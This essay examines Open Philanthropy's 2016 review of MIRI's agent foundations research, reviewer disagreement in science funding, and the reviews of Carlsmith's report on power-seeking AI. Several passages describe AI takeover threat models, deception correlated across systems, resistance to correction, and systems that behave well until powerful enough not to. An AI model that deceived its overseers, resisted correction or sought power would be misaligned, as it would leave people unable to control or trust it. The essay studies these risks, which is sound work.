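Some of the other criticism came from a difference in goals. The reviewer wanted MIRI to use the existing framework for learning with delays. Soares admitted that the notation was stranger than necessary because "we aren't natives to this subfield", but said that MIRI was working on a different problem. Its forecaster receives the results of every possible computer program as they come in and must learn to predict whichever ones are predictable. Most of the usual simplifications would have changed that problem.

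That explains why the paper looks so odd, but it doesn't show whether the paper achieves much. The second external reviewer considered the set-up too general for useful theory or practical use, and Soares agreed with almost all of that review. The adviser thought the result was close to something researchers already knew, which is that seeing the examples in an unrepresentative order does little harm if one of the available models is exactly right.

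### Disagreement about quality and disagreement about relevance

The published verdicts look much more consistent with the two kinds of judgement in separate columns:

| Paper | External reviewers on the work | Advisers on its promise for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | An important milestone, not yet tried in practice | "Fairly typical" (one adviser); "less promising than usual" (the other) |
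| *Inductive Coherence* | Apparently sound, but not very interesting | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | An easy idea with a proof that needed more rigour | "No special claim to relevance" or "less promising than usual" |

The external reviewers who read the same paper largely agreed about its quality, and the published adviser ratings are close together. A real clash between the two groups would require an external reviewer to call a paper good mathematics and an adviser to call it bad mathematics, and the published reviews contain no such case.

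Only some of the advisers' doubts were about relevance. One adviser thought the HOL paper made progress if the obstacle was real. The advisers whose reviews of the other two papers are public thought those results did little about the obstacle even if it existed. Someone who fully accepted MIRI's view of AI could therefore dismiss the objections to the HOL paper, but would still have to answer the objections to the other two.

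Open Philanthropy concluded that the reviewed work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the HOL paper as the notable exception. It also asked the advisers to assess the papers' combined output. According to its summary, they thought an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce about as much in one to three years. The advisers considered the lack of supervision important, since a supervised student would get substantially more done in that time.

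This comparison is harsh, because the four written papers had seven authors between them. It is also rough, because the authors had other work, the papers were only a selection of MIRI's output, and the estimate came from the advisers, some of whom had said they could not judge the HOL paper's technical merit. The comparison concerns productivity, so it would still be accurate if one of the papers turned out to be very useful.

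In its public response to the grant, MIRI (2016) called the reviewers' technical criticisms generally reasonable. Soares wrote that he either agreed with them or thought the disagreement would take a longer conversation to resolve.

He expected that conversation to be about how hard it would be to align the first smarter-than-human systems without understanding their reasoning, and how easily basic research could change which kind of AI came first, because he thought he and the advisers disagreed about both. He did not think they disagreed about how likely people were, by default, to understand those systems' reasoning. If he was right, better papers would have earned MIRI better reviews for quality but would not have changed many minds about relevance.

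### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy later asked a different group of reviewers about the danger from AI directly. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, one of its analysts, drafted *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith's own estimates multiply to about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe.

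The collection *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* contains twelve reviews, and a later addition covers 21 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting who took part through the company Good Judgment. Their overall probabilities of catastrophe were:

| Background | Reviewer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Academic philosophers | Ben Levinstein | 12% |
| | Christian Tarsney | 3.5% |
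| | David Wallace | 2% |
| | David Thorstad | 0.00002% |
| Community researchers | Nate Soares | more than 77% |
| | Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% |
| | Eli Lifland | 30% |
| | Neel Nanda | 9% |
| | Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% |
| | Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% |
| Forecasters | 21 superforecasters, working alone | median 0.3% |
| | Superforecasters, after discussion | median 1% |
| Others | Anonymous software engineer on an AI research team | 2% |
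| | Anonymous academic computer scientist | less than 0.001% |

The grouping is approximate. Lifland is also a forecaster, and Aschenbrenner described himself as "less steeped in the AI debate". The reviewers wrote at different times between 2021 and 2023, when opinions about AI were changing quickly.

The median estimate is about 20 per cent for the community researchers and about 3 per cent for the philosophers, so background seems to matter. But it is a poor guide to any one reviewer's estimate. Soares and Garfinkel are in the same group, and Soares's estimate is almost 200 times Garfinkel's. A funder that chose two community researchers to represent "the alignment view" could have got almost any answer.

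The premises give a better idea of where people part ways. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, compared the superforecasters' final answers with his own. The table adds two of the original reviewers:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and understands its situation well enough to be dangerous | 65% | 80% | 30% | 77% |
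| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% | 15% | 75% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| This ends with almost everyone permanently losing power | 40% | 5% | 30% | 95% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 75% | 98% |
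| Overall | 5% | 1% | 0.4% | 65% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about whether people could build safe systems, but much more confident that any failures would not escalate. Thorstad gave the third premise, on the difficulty of alignment, a probability of 0.1 per cent. He and the superforecasters are all sceptical about catastrophe, but they would give a funder opposite advice about alignment research, because the superforecasters think there probably is a hard technical problem and Thorstad thinks there almost certainly isn't.

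Garfinkel and Kokotajlo reach very different estimates because the small differences between their answers are in the same direction and multiply. Their largest disagreement, on the difficulty of alignment, is a factor of five. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44 per cent, over 100 times Garfinkel's 0.4 per cent. (Kokotajlo's overall figure is higher still, because he thought that multiplying so many stages biases the answer downwards.) A funder that saw only the overall figures might think one of them had made an enormous mistake.

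The written comments contain arguments that are missing from the numbers. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) argued that the world already contains powerful agents with bad aims, including some states and companies, and that competition keeps them in check. Carlsmith replied that humans compete with each other all the time and no single human has taken over the world, but chimpanzees have still lost control of their future. Competition between AI systems would protect people only if people could still compete using the AI they control.

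Aschenbrenner also doubted that many different systems would all deceive people in the same way. Carlsmith answered that they wouldn't need to coordinate, because if nobody has worked out how to align such systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. Aschenbrenner's estimate was low, but he said it could change substantially if researchers investigated deception that is correlated across systems and sudden jumps in capability. Those two research topics are probably the most useful part of the review for a funder.

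### How much reviewers disagree in established fields

A funder can't learn much from a split panel without knowing how often panels split in fields that have shared standards. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH's review process and compared 43 reviewers' scores and written critiques of the same 25 applications. They found no agreement about the applications' quality in either the scores or the critiques. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed.

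Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes one of the researchers, who attributes the disagreement to differences in scoring. Each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. The weaker proposals had already been removed, according to UW–Madison's account of the study, so the finding is about telling good proposals from each other. Reviewers find bad proposals easier to judge. Gallo and colleagues found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a weaker application deserved funding 81 to 82 per cent of the time, but only 33 to 35 per cent of the time for the top-scoring applications. The reviewers' expertise made almost no difference to how often they agreed.

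In 2014 the organisers of the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two independent committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 25.9 per cent. According to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), each committee accepted only about half the papers that the other accepted.

The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, when the field was much larger. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed about 23.0 per cent of the duplicated papers. Two committees that each accepted 22.7 per cent of papers at random would disagree about 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35 per cent, so the actual rate was about a third lower than chance would produce. Many of the disputes were over borderline papers. Counting near misses as agreement, such as a narrow acceptance by one committee and a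 rejection by the other, lowers the disagreement to 16.0 per cent.

Research funders measure the same thing with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree*, report earlier figures for a single reviewer of 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund. A common standard for good reliability is 0.75. If one reviewer has a reliability of r, the average of k reviewers has a reliability of

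kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If the correlation between individual reviewers' scores is 0.26, the average of two reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.41, and the average of four has a reliability of 0.58. It takes nine reviewers to exceed 0.75, but a funder in this field may find only three people who can follow the proofs.

Hesselberg and colleagues also analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Stable tendencies of individual reviewers explained only 3.1 per cent of the variation in disagreement, compared with 24.1 per cent for the applications, and more than half was unexplained. Replacing the reviewers who often disagree with others would therefore reduce disagreement very little. Reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed slightly more than ordinary panel members.

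### How much of the alignment disagreement is ordinary noise

On technical quality, the 2016 panel disagreed no more often than panels in established fields. Both papers whose reviews are public got similar verdicts from their two external reviewers, but this is less impressive because reviewers usually agree about work they consider weak. Kosoy's draft, *Optimal Predictors*, got very mixed reviews. One split in four papers is about the rate at NeurIPS, but four papers are far too few for the match to mean much.

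Noise could also account for the small differences between the advisers' ratings. With only two advisers per paper, Open Philanthropy could not have known whether the HOL paper was more promising for safety than the other two or had just been given a more generous adviser.

The dispute between MIRI and the advisers about relevance is different because Soares and the advisers gave reasons that were consistent across several papers. Soares's view also lasted. In 2016 he thought that alignment would be very hard without a principled understanding of how AI reasons, and when he reviewed Carlsmith's report years later, he gave a 95 per cent probability to a premise much like Carlsmith's third. A new panel might rank MIRI's papers differently, but it would probably run into the same dispute.

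The estimates of catastrophe differ because of both real disagreement and noise, and a few reviewers' answers show some of the noise. Garfinkel was surprised that his answers multiplied to 0.4 per cent, and said he would have predicted closer to a couple of per cent. One superforecaster's answers to the six premises also multiply to 0.4 per cent, but their overall estimate was 15 per cent. Asking for one overall estimate instead of an answer to each premise can therefore change a person's result by a factor of five, or even nearly forty.

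Garfinkel and Kokotajlo both gave estimates by each method. When both multiply their premises, Kokotajlo's estimate is about 110 times Garfinkel's. When both judge the overall risk directly, it is about 30 times as high, at 65 per cent against roughly 2 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, which treats every tenfold difference as equal, the second gap is about a quarter smaller than the first. This is only one pair of reviewers, and Garfinkel gave the 2 per cent from memory, but it suggests that most of their disagreement would remain with a better questionnaire.

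Averaging does not solve the problem. The mean of the twelve original estimates is about 17 per cent and the median is about 3 per cent, and Soares's and Kokotajlo's estimates make up 70 per cent of the sum of all twelve. Neither average represents a view that most reviewers held. A funder would learn more by asking each reviewer for an overall estimate, then for estimates of the separate premises, and then for the overall estimate again a few weeks later. If a reviewer's two overall estimates differ by a factor of five, a fivefold gap between two reviewers is not worth a meeting, but a hundredfold gap probably is.

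## Telling weak research from reviewers who lack the background

An unfavourable review can mean that the research is weak, or that the reviewer did not know enough to see its value. Looking at the same documents after the 2016 reviews, Gregory Lewis thought MIRI was probably doing weak research, while Nate Soares thought the reviewers had lacked the time and context to judge it. The two explanations lead a funder to different expectations, for example about which criticisms will survive a reply and whether reviewers will change their minds once someone explains the work properly.

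### What Soares predicted

Before any reviews came in, Nick Beckstead asked MIRI to forecast them. He offered four categories: "good", "bad", "meh" and "I don't know what this is". Soares published his answers after the review. For the external reviewers, they were:

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What the external reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two unexcited reviews |
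| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two unfavourable reviews, one reporting gaps in the proof |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Unpublished, but "very mixed" according to Open Philanthropy |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | One warm review |

Soares warned that he had not thought hard about these numbers and would probably change them on reflection. He based them partly on peer reviews from IJCAI, a large AI conference, and did not expect Open Philanthropy's reviewers to be kinder.

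He predicted the reviews quite accurately. He thought most reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* would find it well written and correct, but would not see whether the mathematics was hard or what problem it was meant to solve. One reviewer found it clear and apparently correct, but asked why anyone should want the algorithm to have those properties. For *Asymptotic Convergence*, he expected reviewers to complain that MIRI had ignored the usual simplifications in online learning, and they did.

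The numbers also hold up fairly well. Open Philanthropy published five external reviews, two each for *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* and one for the HOL paper. Soares's forecasts imply 2 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.66 good reviews among the five, and there was one. If the reviews were independent, the chance of at least one good review was

1 − 0.8² × 0.92² × 0.9 = 0.51.

So a warm review of a paper he gave a 10 per cent chance doesn't count much against him. He was wrong about why reviewers would dislike that paper, though. He expected most of them not to understand it and a few to object that Gödel had proved the idea impossible, but the actual reviewer understood it thoroughly.

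Soares was most clearly wrong about technical errors. He wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if the reviewers found serious technical flaws, or if anyone said that the result in *Asymptotic Convergence* was incorrect. A reviewer then wrote that gaps in the paper's proof left the validity of its results unestablished. MIRI described the reviews as mostly in line with his predictions, which is fair about their tone but omits this failed prediction. The omission matters because the reviewer could find the gaps only by knowing this kind of probability theory well, so a lack of background cannot explain the criticism.

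Another weakness of the forecasts is that Soares put no probability on "I don't know what this is", although his comments often predicted that reaction. His "meh" category therefore includes both reviewers who understood the paper but were unimpressed and reviewers who never understood it, the two cases a funder most needs to tell apart.

He also forecast the technical advisers' judgments, separating progress on MIRI's agenda from importance for AI risk. For *Inductive Coherence*, he gave a 45 per cent chance that an adviser would call the progress good, but only a 20 per cent chance that an adviser would say the same of the importance. For the HOL paper, the figures were 50 and 15 per cent. He added that he would be very surprised if an adviser claimed to understand both the result in *Inductive Coherence* and exactly why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty, but still thought the result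 had no bearing on it.

No published adviser review makes all of those claims. The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* thought it "very possible" that they had misjudged the result. The adviser for *Asymptotic Convergence* was not entirely sure what obstacles to safe AI MIRI had in mind. This uncertainty is probably the best evidence in the reviews for Soares's side, because he predicted it and the advisers reported it themselves.

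### How much one bad review should change a funder's mind

Open Philanthropy acknowledged the problem when it explained the grant. MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, a bad review is weak evidence that the research is weak. By Bayes' theorem, the strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely a bad review is when the research is weak than when it is good.

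Suppose a funder thinks a paper is equally likely to be valuable or weak. Take Soares's 8 per cent for *Asymptotic Convergence* as the chance that a valuable paper gets a good review, and assume that a weak paper gets one 3 per cent of the time. The 3 per cent is made up for the example. Among 100 valuable papers and 100 weak ones, reviewers would then praise 8 of the valuable papers and 3 of the weak ones:

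- After an unfavourable review, the chance that the paper is valuable is 92 / (92 + 97), or about 49 per cent.
- After a favourable review, it is 8 / (8 + 3), or about 73 per cent.

An unfavourable review barely changes the funder's mind, because reviewers would dislike nearly all such papers anyway. It would take 21 independent unfavourable reviews to bring the chance below 25 per cent, and some of these topics don't have 21 qualified reviewers.

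These calculations treat the 8 per cent as the chance of a good review given that the paper is valuable. Soares gave an overall forecast for a real paper, so if he had any doubts about its value, his figure averages the chances for valuable and weak papers. With even odds that the paper is valuable and a 3 per cent chance of a good review for a weak one, the chance for a valuable one would have to be 13 per cent to give an average of 8. The probability that the paper is valuable then changes only slightly, to 47 per cent after a bad review and 81 per cent after a good one.

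A more serious problem is that Soares did not find *Asymptotic Convergence* very compelling by itself. His forecast may have been low partly because the paper had little to admire, in which case a funder can learn little from the forecast about how reviewers treat valuable work. Reviews by the same people would be much more informative for a paper that could impress them. Soares put the chance of a good external review at 40 per cent or more for the grain of truth paper, which Open Philanthropy decided not to review. If reviewers praise 40 per cent of valuable papers and 3 per cent of weak ones, an unfavourable review lowers the chance that a paper is valuable from 50 to 38 per cent, and a favourable one raises it to 93.

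The result also depends on the invented 3 per cent rate at which reviewers praise weak papers. If that rate were 8 per cent, the same as for valuable papers, their verdict would carry no information. Reviewers might even prefer weak but conventional papers to valuable but strange ones, in which case a bad review would count in MIRI's favour. A funder should want good evidence before believing this, because people who do worthless research would also like it to be true.

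The word "valuable" also does not distinguish technical quality from relevance. The external reviewer of the HOL paper praised it as a step towards systems that can reason about themselves, but did not assess whether it would make AI safer. That review should raise a funder's opinion of MIRI's technical ability more than their opinion of the research programme.

Finally, the calculation treats all unfavourable reviews alike, but some criticisms are stronger evidence of weak research than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reviewers find gaps like the ones in *Asymptotic Convergence* in 5 per cent of papers by strong groups and 20 per cent of papers by weak ones. If a funder started at even odds, finding such gaps would lower the chance that the group is strong to 20 per cent. A baffled reviewer might write "I can't see why anyone would want this" about excellent work, so that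 comment is weaker evidence than "This inequality holds only for fixed values, and you have used a random one".

Grantees also have an incentive to forecast bad reviews, because bad reviews are easier to dismiss if they were predicted. There's no sign that Soares was doing this. He wrote down beforehand what would surprise him, and one of those things happened. But if funders routinely discounted reviews that the grantee had predicted, other grantees would soon learn to predict the worst.

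### The argument over inferential distance

Rationalist writers use "inferential distance" for how much unfamiliar background someone has to absorb before an argument makes sense to them. Soares thought there was a lot of it between MIRI and the reviewers. Lewis did not accept this as an excuse and could hardly imagine a fairer hearing than MIRI had received. Lewis noted that two of the people involved, Daniel Dewey and Paul Christiano, had previously worked with MIRI, and also pointed to Dewey's 100 hours of study and to the outside specialists. Lewis wrote that blaming the result on a lack of understanding made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group".

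Lewis added that if MIRI could not convince someone like Dewey, its chances of partnering with the wider AI community looked grim. This is a problem even if MIRI is right about the mathematics, because other people would have to understand its results to use them, unless MIRI planned to build advanced AI alone.

Soares replied that the gap was no surprise for most of the advisers, because MIRI had not talked much with Christopher Olah, Dario Amodei or Jacob Steinhardt about why it chose these problems. The gap with Dewey did surprise him, because Dewey knew the field well and both sides had put in a lot of time. He suggested it arose partly because MIRI had been thinking about these problems for over a decade, had ruled out many obvious approaches, and deliberately chose topics that look unimportant or intractable to academia and industry. He also said that parts of alignment research took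 the equivalent of several university courses to understand, but nobody had written the textbooks.

It is normal for a subject to require several courses, as most of modern mathematics does. An outsider can trust algebraic geometry without taking the courses because thousands of people with no loyalty to one another have taken them and agree about which theorems matter. In 2016, most of the people who had learned MIRI's way of thinking had learned it from MIRI or its friends, so an outsider could not tell whether understanding the work had led them to agree with MIRI or whether they had come to understand it because they already agreed.

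Soares also blamed himself. Dewey's early questions were like "What would go wrong with an advanced AI system if its programmers did not understand logical uncertainty?" Soares tried to answer them directly, but later decided he should have said at once that MIRI mostly didn't choose its topics to prevent particular failures, and that he thought doing so was a poor way to find useful research.

Midway through the process, Dewey wrote up what he had learned. The document revealed many misunderstandings, including places where Soares thought he had explained one concept and Dewey had understood a very different one. Soares said he should have spent much more time asking Dewey to explain the ideas back to him.

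This makes Dewey's 100 hours weaker evidence that he understood MIRI's research, since he spent an unknown number of them learning the wrong thing. But Soares also admitted that he had not sufficiently clarified several of the concepts in his own head. If so, some of the difficulty came from the research, not the reviewers, which is a real criticism of a programme whose main product is supposed to be clearer concepts.

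### Four arguments for the same research

Reviewers may also have struggled because there was no single argument for them to learn. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, Rice and Manheim (2022) surveyed published papers and informal discussions and found four different arguments for HRAD. The arguments partly conflict, and supporters have sometimes used several of them or left it unclear which one they meant. The advisers' main objection was that future AI will consist of trained systems that rely on rules of thumb. The last column below shows how that objection applies to each argument.

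| Argument | What it claims | If future AI relies on learned rules of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | HRAD teaches us something useful about safety, though other research may be better | It may still be useful, but has to compete with research on those systems |
| Deconfusion | People cannot align advanced AI while they are confused about what reasoning and agency are | It survives if the clearer concepts also apply to learned reasoning |
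| Precise specification | A theory of rationality can be exact enough to build a safe AI from the ground up | It fails unless someone builds AI from the theory instead |
| Prediction | A theory of rationality can be exact enough to predict how any AI will behave | It still applies, but the theory has to explain systems that nobody designed to fit it |

Rice and Manheim compare the last two arguments to "there exists" and "for all" statements in logic. Precise specification needs a theory that works for at least one advanced system, while prediction needs one that works for every such system. The deconfusion argument requires less than a finished theory. Its supporters say that trying to align AI without deconfusion would be like trying to reach the Moon before anyone had invented calculus.

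If an adviser refuted the case for precise specification, a defender of MIRI could therefore reply sincerely that MIRI had meant deconfusion all along. Soares's replies to the 2016 reviews are closest to the deconfusion argument. He wrote that MIRI imagined trying to design an aligned system in theory, perhaps with a computer the size of Jupiter, and looked for steps that nobody knew how to take even then. He said it did not usually work backwards from imagined disasters.

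In early 2017 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, set out the argument more explicitly in a post that MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced. But she also wrote that MIRI's focus on problems like decision theory rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly, so even a reviewer who had read everything MIRI had published would have lacked some of its reasons. Since the 2016 reviewers did not have Taylor's post, it is not surprising that they had trouble judging the research.

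### Dewey's tests

In 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of HRAD and considered whether social barriers or bad communication might explain AI researchers' lack of interest in it. MIRI was outside academia and did not write like an academic group. Dewey thought these barriers explained some of the lack of interest, but he had two reasons for thinking they did not explain most of it.

One was that the reviewers' accounts of the papers' main questions, conclusions and intended connection to AI risk seemed thoughtful to Dewey and, as far as he could tell, accurate. Some reviewers had also found some of the work novel and impressive. Dewey would have expected less accurate and more broadly dismissive reviews if the reviewers had been reacting to MIRI's reputation or had failed to follow the papers.

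The published Open Philanthropy reviews support this for the mathematics. An external reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* correctly explained the problem with the distant digit of pi, then said they were not very impressed by the solution. The panel also distinguished between MIRI's papers, since the specialist on theorem provers was enthusiastic and the specialists on online learning were not. Reviewers who couldn't understand MIRI's work would have had no reason to like one paper so much more than the others.

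The reviewers did less well at explaining MIRI's purposes. Soares called the account of MIRI's concern in one of the four published adviser reviews more or less consistent with his views, and said that another didn't quite capture his thinking. A third adviser left the question blank. The fourth offered several guesses, which Soares found plausible but mostly beside the point, and mentioned Soares's main reason only in passing. Dewey's test shows that the reviewers were competent to judge technical quality, but it is much weaker evidence that they understood the case for relevance.

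His other reason was that AI researchers had taken up different ideas from MIRI, including how to specify human values for a machine and "corrigibility", which means designing a system so that it does not resist correction. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley had published papers on these topics. Its founder, Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, had made value alignment a central theme of his work. The technical advisers also consistently found these topics more promising.

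This is a rough controlled comparison. The organisation, its reputation and its unusual style were the same but the reception differed, so prejudice against MIRI cannot be the main explanation. Reviewers' lack of background still could be, because it is easier to see why a machine should accept correction than why it needs a theory of logical uncertainty, and the easier idea would spread first even if both were equally good.

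Dewey said he had too little contact with the external reviewers to be more than moderately confident that their opinions did not come from social or communication problems. He was much more confident of this with the technical advisers, whom he had talked to at length, and their assessment was probably the biggest single influence on his view of researchers' interest in HRAD.

### The counterexample from decision theory

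Dewey then gave an example that counted against his own argument. He was "pretty sure" that MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, but few professional philosophers had taken it up.

The work concerns cases like Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers you a closed box and an open one containing $1,000, and has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Causal decision theory, which judges a choice only by its effects, recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed one. People who follow it usually leave with $1,000. Evidential decision theory, which treats your choice as evidence about the world, recommends taking only the closed box, and people who follow it usually get the million. But it can go wrong in medical versions of the problem, such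 as one where a gene causes both a harmless habit and a disease. The theory recommends against the habit because it is evidence of the disease, even though giving it up would not prevent the disease. Soares and Fallenstein looked for a single principled rule that does well in both kinds of case.

Dewey thought that philosophers' indifference came from social dynamics and poor communication. He based this mostly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who he knew had seriously evaluated the work, and partly on the absence of good objections. He accepted that the same could in principle have happened to HRAD among AI researchers, but there was no equivalent group of AI researchers who had studied HRAD seriously and thought it was excellent.

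Lewis drew the opposite conclusion from the same lack of uptake, calling MIRI's decision theory an "underwhelming blockbuster" that MIRI had promoted heavily but that had since remained obscure. Soares disputed this, saying the theory had attracted a lot of interest from professional decision theorists at a conference in Cambridge. Rice and Manheim give a reason why obscurity might not mean much. Academic decision theory mostly compares the causal and evidential theories, while MIRI worked almost entirely on a new one, and none of the disciplines that HRAD draws on had fully evaluated it by 2022.

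Lack of uptake is therefore poor evidence against the work until someone finds out why people did not take it up. Dewey sensibly ignored the many people who never looked at the work and asked the few who did. But people who spend months on an unfashionable theory often liked it from the start. A funder could reduce this bias by choosing several philosophers who have no opinion of the work yet and paying them to evaluate it.

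### What MIRI and the advisers disagreed about

Soares suspected two underlying disagreements, which better explanations would not have resolved. One was about how hard alignment is without a principled understanding of how AI reasons, and the other was about whether basic research can change which kind of AI comes first.

By 2017 Dewey could summarize MIRI's view of the first question in a way that Soares called decent. On this view, advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough. If its designers have no satisfying account of how it should reason, they will make many mistakes, and even a minor one could be catastrophic. Soares corrected only the last step, saying that many mistakes that seem small early in the design make a system extremely hard to align later. He compared them to the early 1970s decision to have the C programming language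 mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programmers were still dealing with the resulting security flaws decades later.

Dewey agreed with much of this but was not convinced. He thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If a lack of deep understanding caused unforeseen problems, he expected some of them to show up in earlier, weaker systems, where researchers watching for them could notice. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether the warnings will come in time. Dewey accepted that some failures would give no warning, particularly those in which a system behaves well until it is powerful enough not to need to.

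Taylor's post gives another reason for MIRI's pessimism. It distinguishes reasoning designers understand from reasoning a system learns. The designers of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, understood how it searched through possible moves and how its networks were trained. They did not have the same understanding of how the trained networks judged a position. MIRI feared that in a very capable AI, the learned part would do most of the planning and might pursue a goal nobody had chosen. A critic can accept the distinction and still expect the understood part to keep controlling the system, or think that researchers can align the learned part directly.

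The underlying question is what intelligence is like. In 2018 Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" for a mindset. The wiki entry *Something like realism about rationality* quotes his description of it, in which reasoning and intelligence are "more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum has an exact definition that physicists can build further theory on. Evolutionary fitness is a useful idea, but what makes an animal fit depends on messy details of its surroundings. If intelligence is like momentum, it makes sense to look for its laws before building it. The entry adds "something like" because the debaters do not agree on what their disagreement is.

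Soares's second disagreement was about influence. The advisers could have accepted his whole case for understanding AI and still voted against the grant because they thought the world would build something else first. MIRI later moved closer to the sceptics on this point. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), MIRI left agent foundations because it had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time. It could change its mind about timing without deciding that the problems were unimportant or the papers poor.

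A reviewer can understand the work, including its proofs, and still reject it because of one of these questions. In that case, it is wrong to call the reviewer uninformed or the research technically weak.

### Checks a funder can run

Forecasts are the quickest check, because they take the grantee about an hour. The funder should ask for two sets: what reviewers will say if the work is as good as the grantee believes, and what they will say if it isn't. If the two sets are the same, the grantee expects the review to be useless, and the funder should ask what would be better before commissioning it. The forecasts should include a separate probability that a reviewer will say "I don't understand this." A sceptic should make forecasts too, so that the grantee's pessimism is not the only benchmark. The most useful question is what would surprise the grantee, since Soares's answers to it gave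 each side its best evidence.

Next, the grantee has to commit in writing to one main argument for the work, such as deconfusion or precise specification, so that they can't change it later. Each reviewer should then write half a page on why the grantee thinks the work matters, and the grantee should grade it before the reviewer gives a verdict. Dewey's write-up did some of this by accident, but only midway through the process. A reviewer who fails can still report on the proofs, but the funder should give little weight to their opinion on relevance.

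The grantee should also be able to answer the first reports before the funder decides. MIRI drafted its public replies only after Open Philanthropy had decided on the grant, though they contained information a decision-maker would have wanted. Soares conceded the gaps in the proof of *Asymptotic Convergence* but showed that the standard method one reviewer recommended fails on an example in the paper. The funder could not have known from the review alone that only the criticism of the proof would hold up.

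Reviewers should then write down whether the reply changed their minds, and about what. As a small example, the adviser who added a note to the review of *Asymptotic Convergence* after talking to the others thought the general approach was worth someone exploring, but the published review still rated the paper poorly. Missing background explained some of that reviewer's doubt about the direction but little of their low opinion of the paper.

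Long conversations can also win a reviewer over through friendliness or fatigue. To guard against this, the funder could ask someone who has never met the grantee to read the written exchange and judge whose arguments were stronger. If several capable reviewers try to restate the case and none can do it to the grantee's satisfaction, the funder still won't know whether the research is good. It could then make a small grant for someone to write the missing textbook, and repeat the review once reviewers can read it.

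## Turning the reviews into a grant decision

Open Philanthropy had a low opinion of MIRI's agent foundations research after reviewing it in 2016, but still gave MIRI $500,000. Over the next four years it awarded another $14 million in general support, without reporting that it had become convinced of the research's value.

### Why $500,000

Nick Beckstead, Daniel Dewey and Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, could see a case for giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. With $1.5 million a year, MIRI would have stopped prioritizing fundraising and hired researchers as fast as it could. The reviews ruled out a grant that large, but Open Philanthropy had several reasons to give something, many of which had little to do with the papers.

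Open Philanthropy doubted its own assessment, because few people were clearly qualified to judge the research and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most favourable. If the reviewers had underestimated MIRI, a grant could be very valuable, because ordinary research funders were unlikely to support the work. This is a reasonable argument for a small, speculative grant, but it applies to any project that nobody can assess, so Open Philanthropy needed other reasons to choose MIRI over other obscure research groups.

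One benefit was intellectual diversity. Open Philanthropy thought it useful for some people in the field to concentrate on how standard approaches could fail, and MIRI's pessimism suited it to that work. Open Philanthropy also expected MIRI to bring new people into safety research without drawing many away from the top AI labs, where Open Philanthropy guessed they would do more good. These benefits don't depend on any particular theorem, so they can remain even if a technical review is negative.

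MIRI's record also counted in its favor. It had been writing in depth about how to give machines the right values since at least 2001, when few others paid attention, and the advisers and decision-makers broadly agreed that it deserved some money in recognition. Rewarding such work afterwards gives other people a reason to take up unpopular problems. Open Philanthropy also thought that because MIRI had done good in ways that were hard to predict, it might do so again. This second reason is less convincing, because MIRI had succeeded at drawing attention to a problem, while by 2016 it was mainly working on solutions.

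Part of the grant paid MIRI for participating in the review. Its senior staff had put in several times as much work as charities usually do for a "participation grant" from GiveWell, though Open Philanthropy said this would not have justified the whole amount. Paying grantees for their time is a good idea, since otherwise only organisations that expect a grant will agree to a long review, but it would be cleaner to pay them separately and before the verdict.

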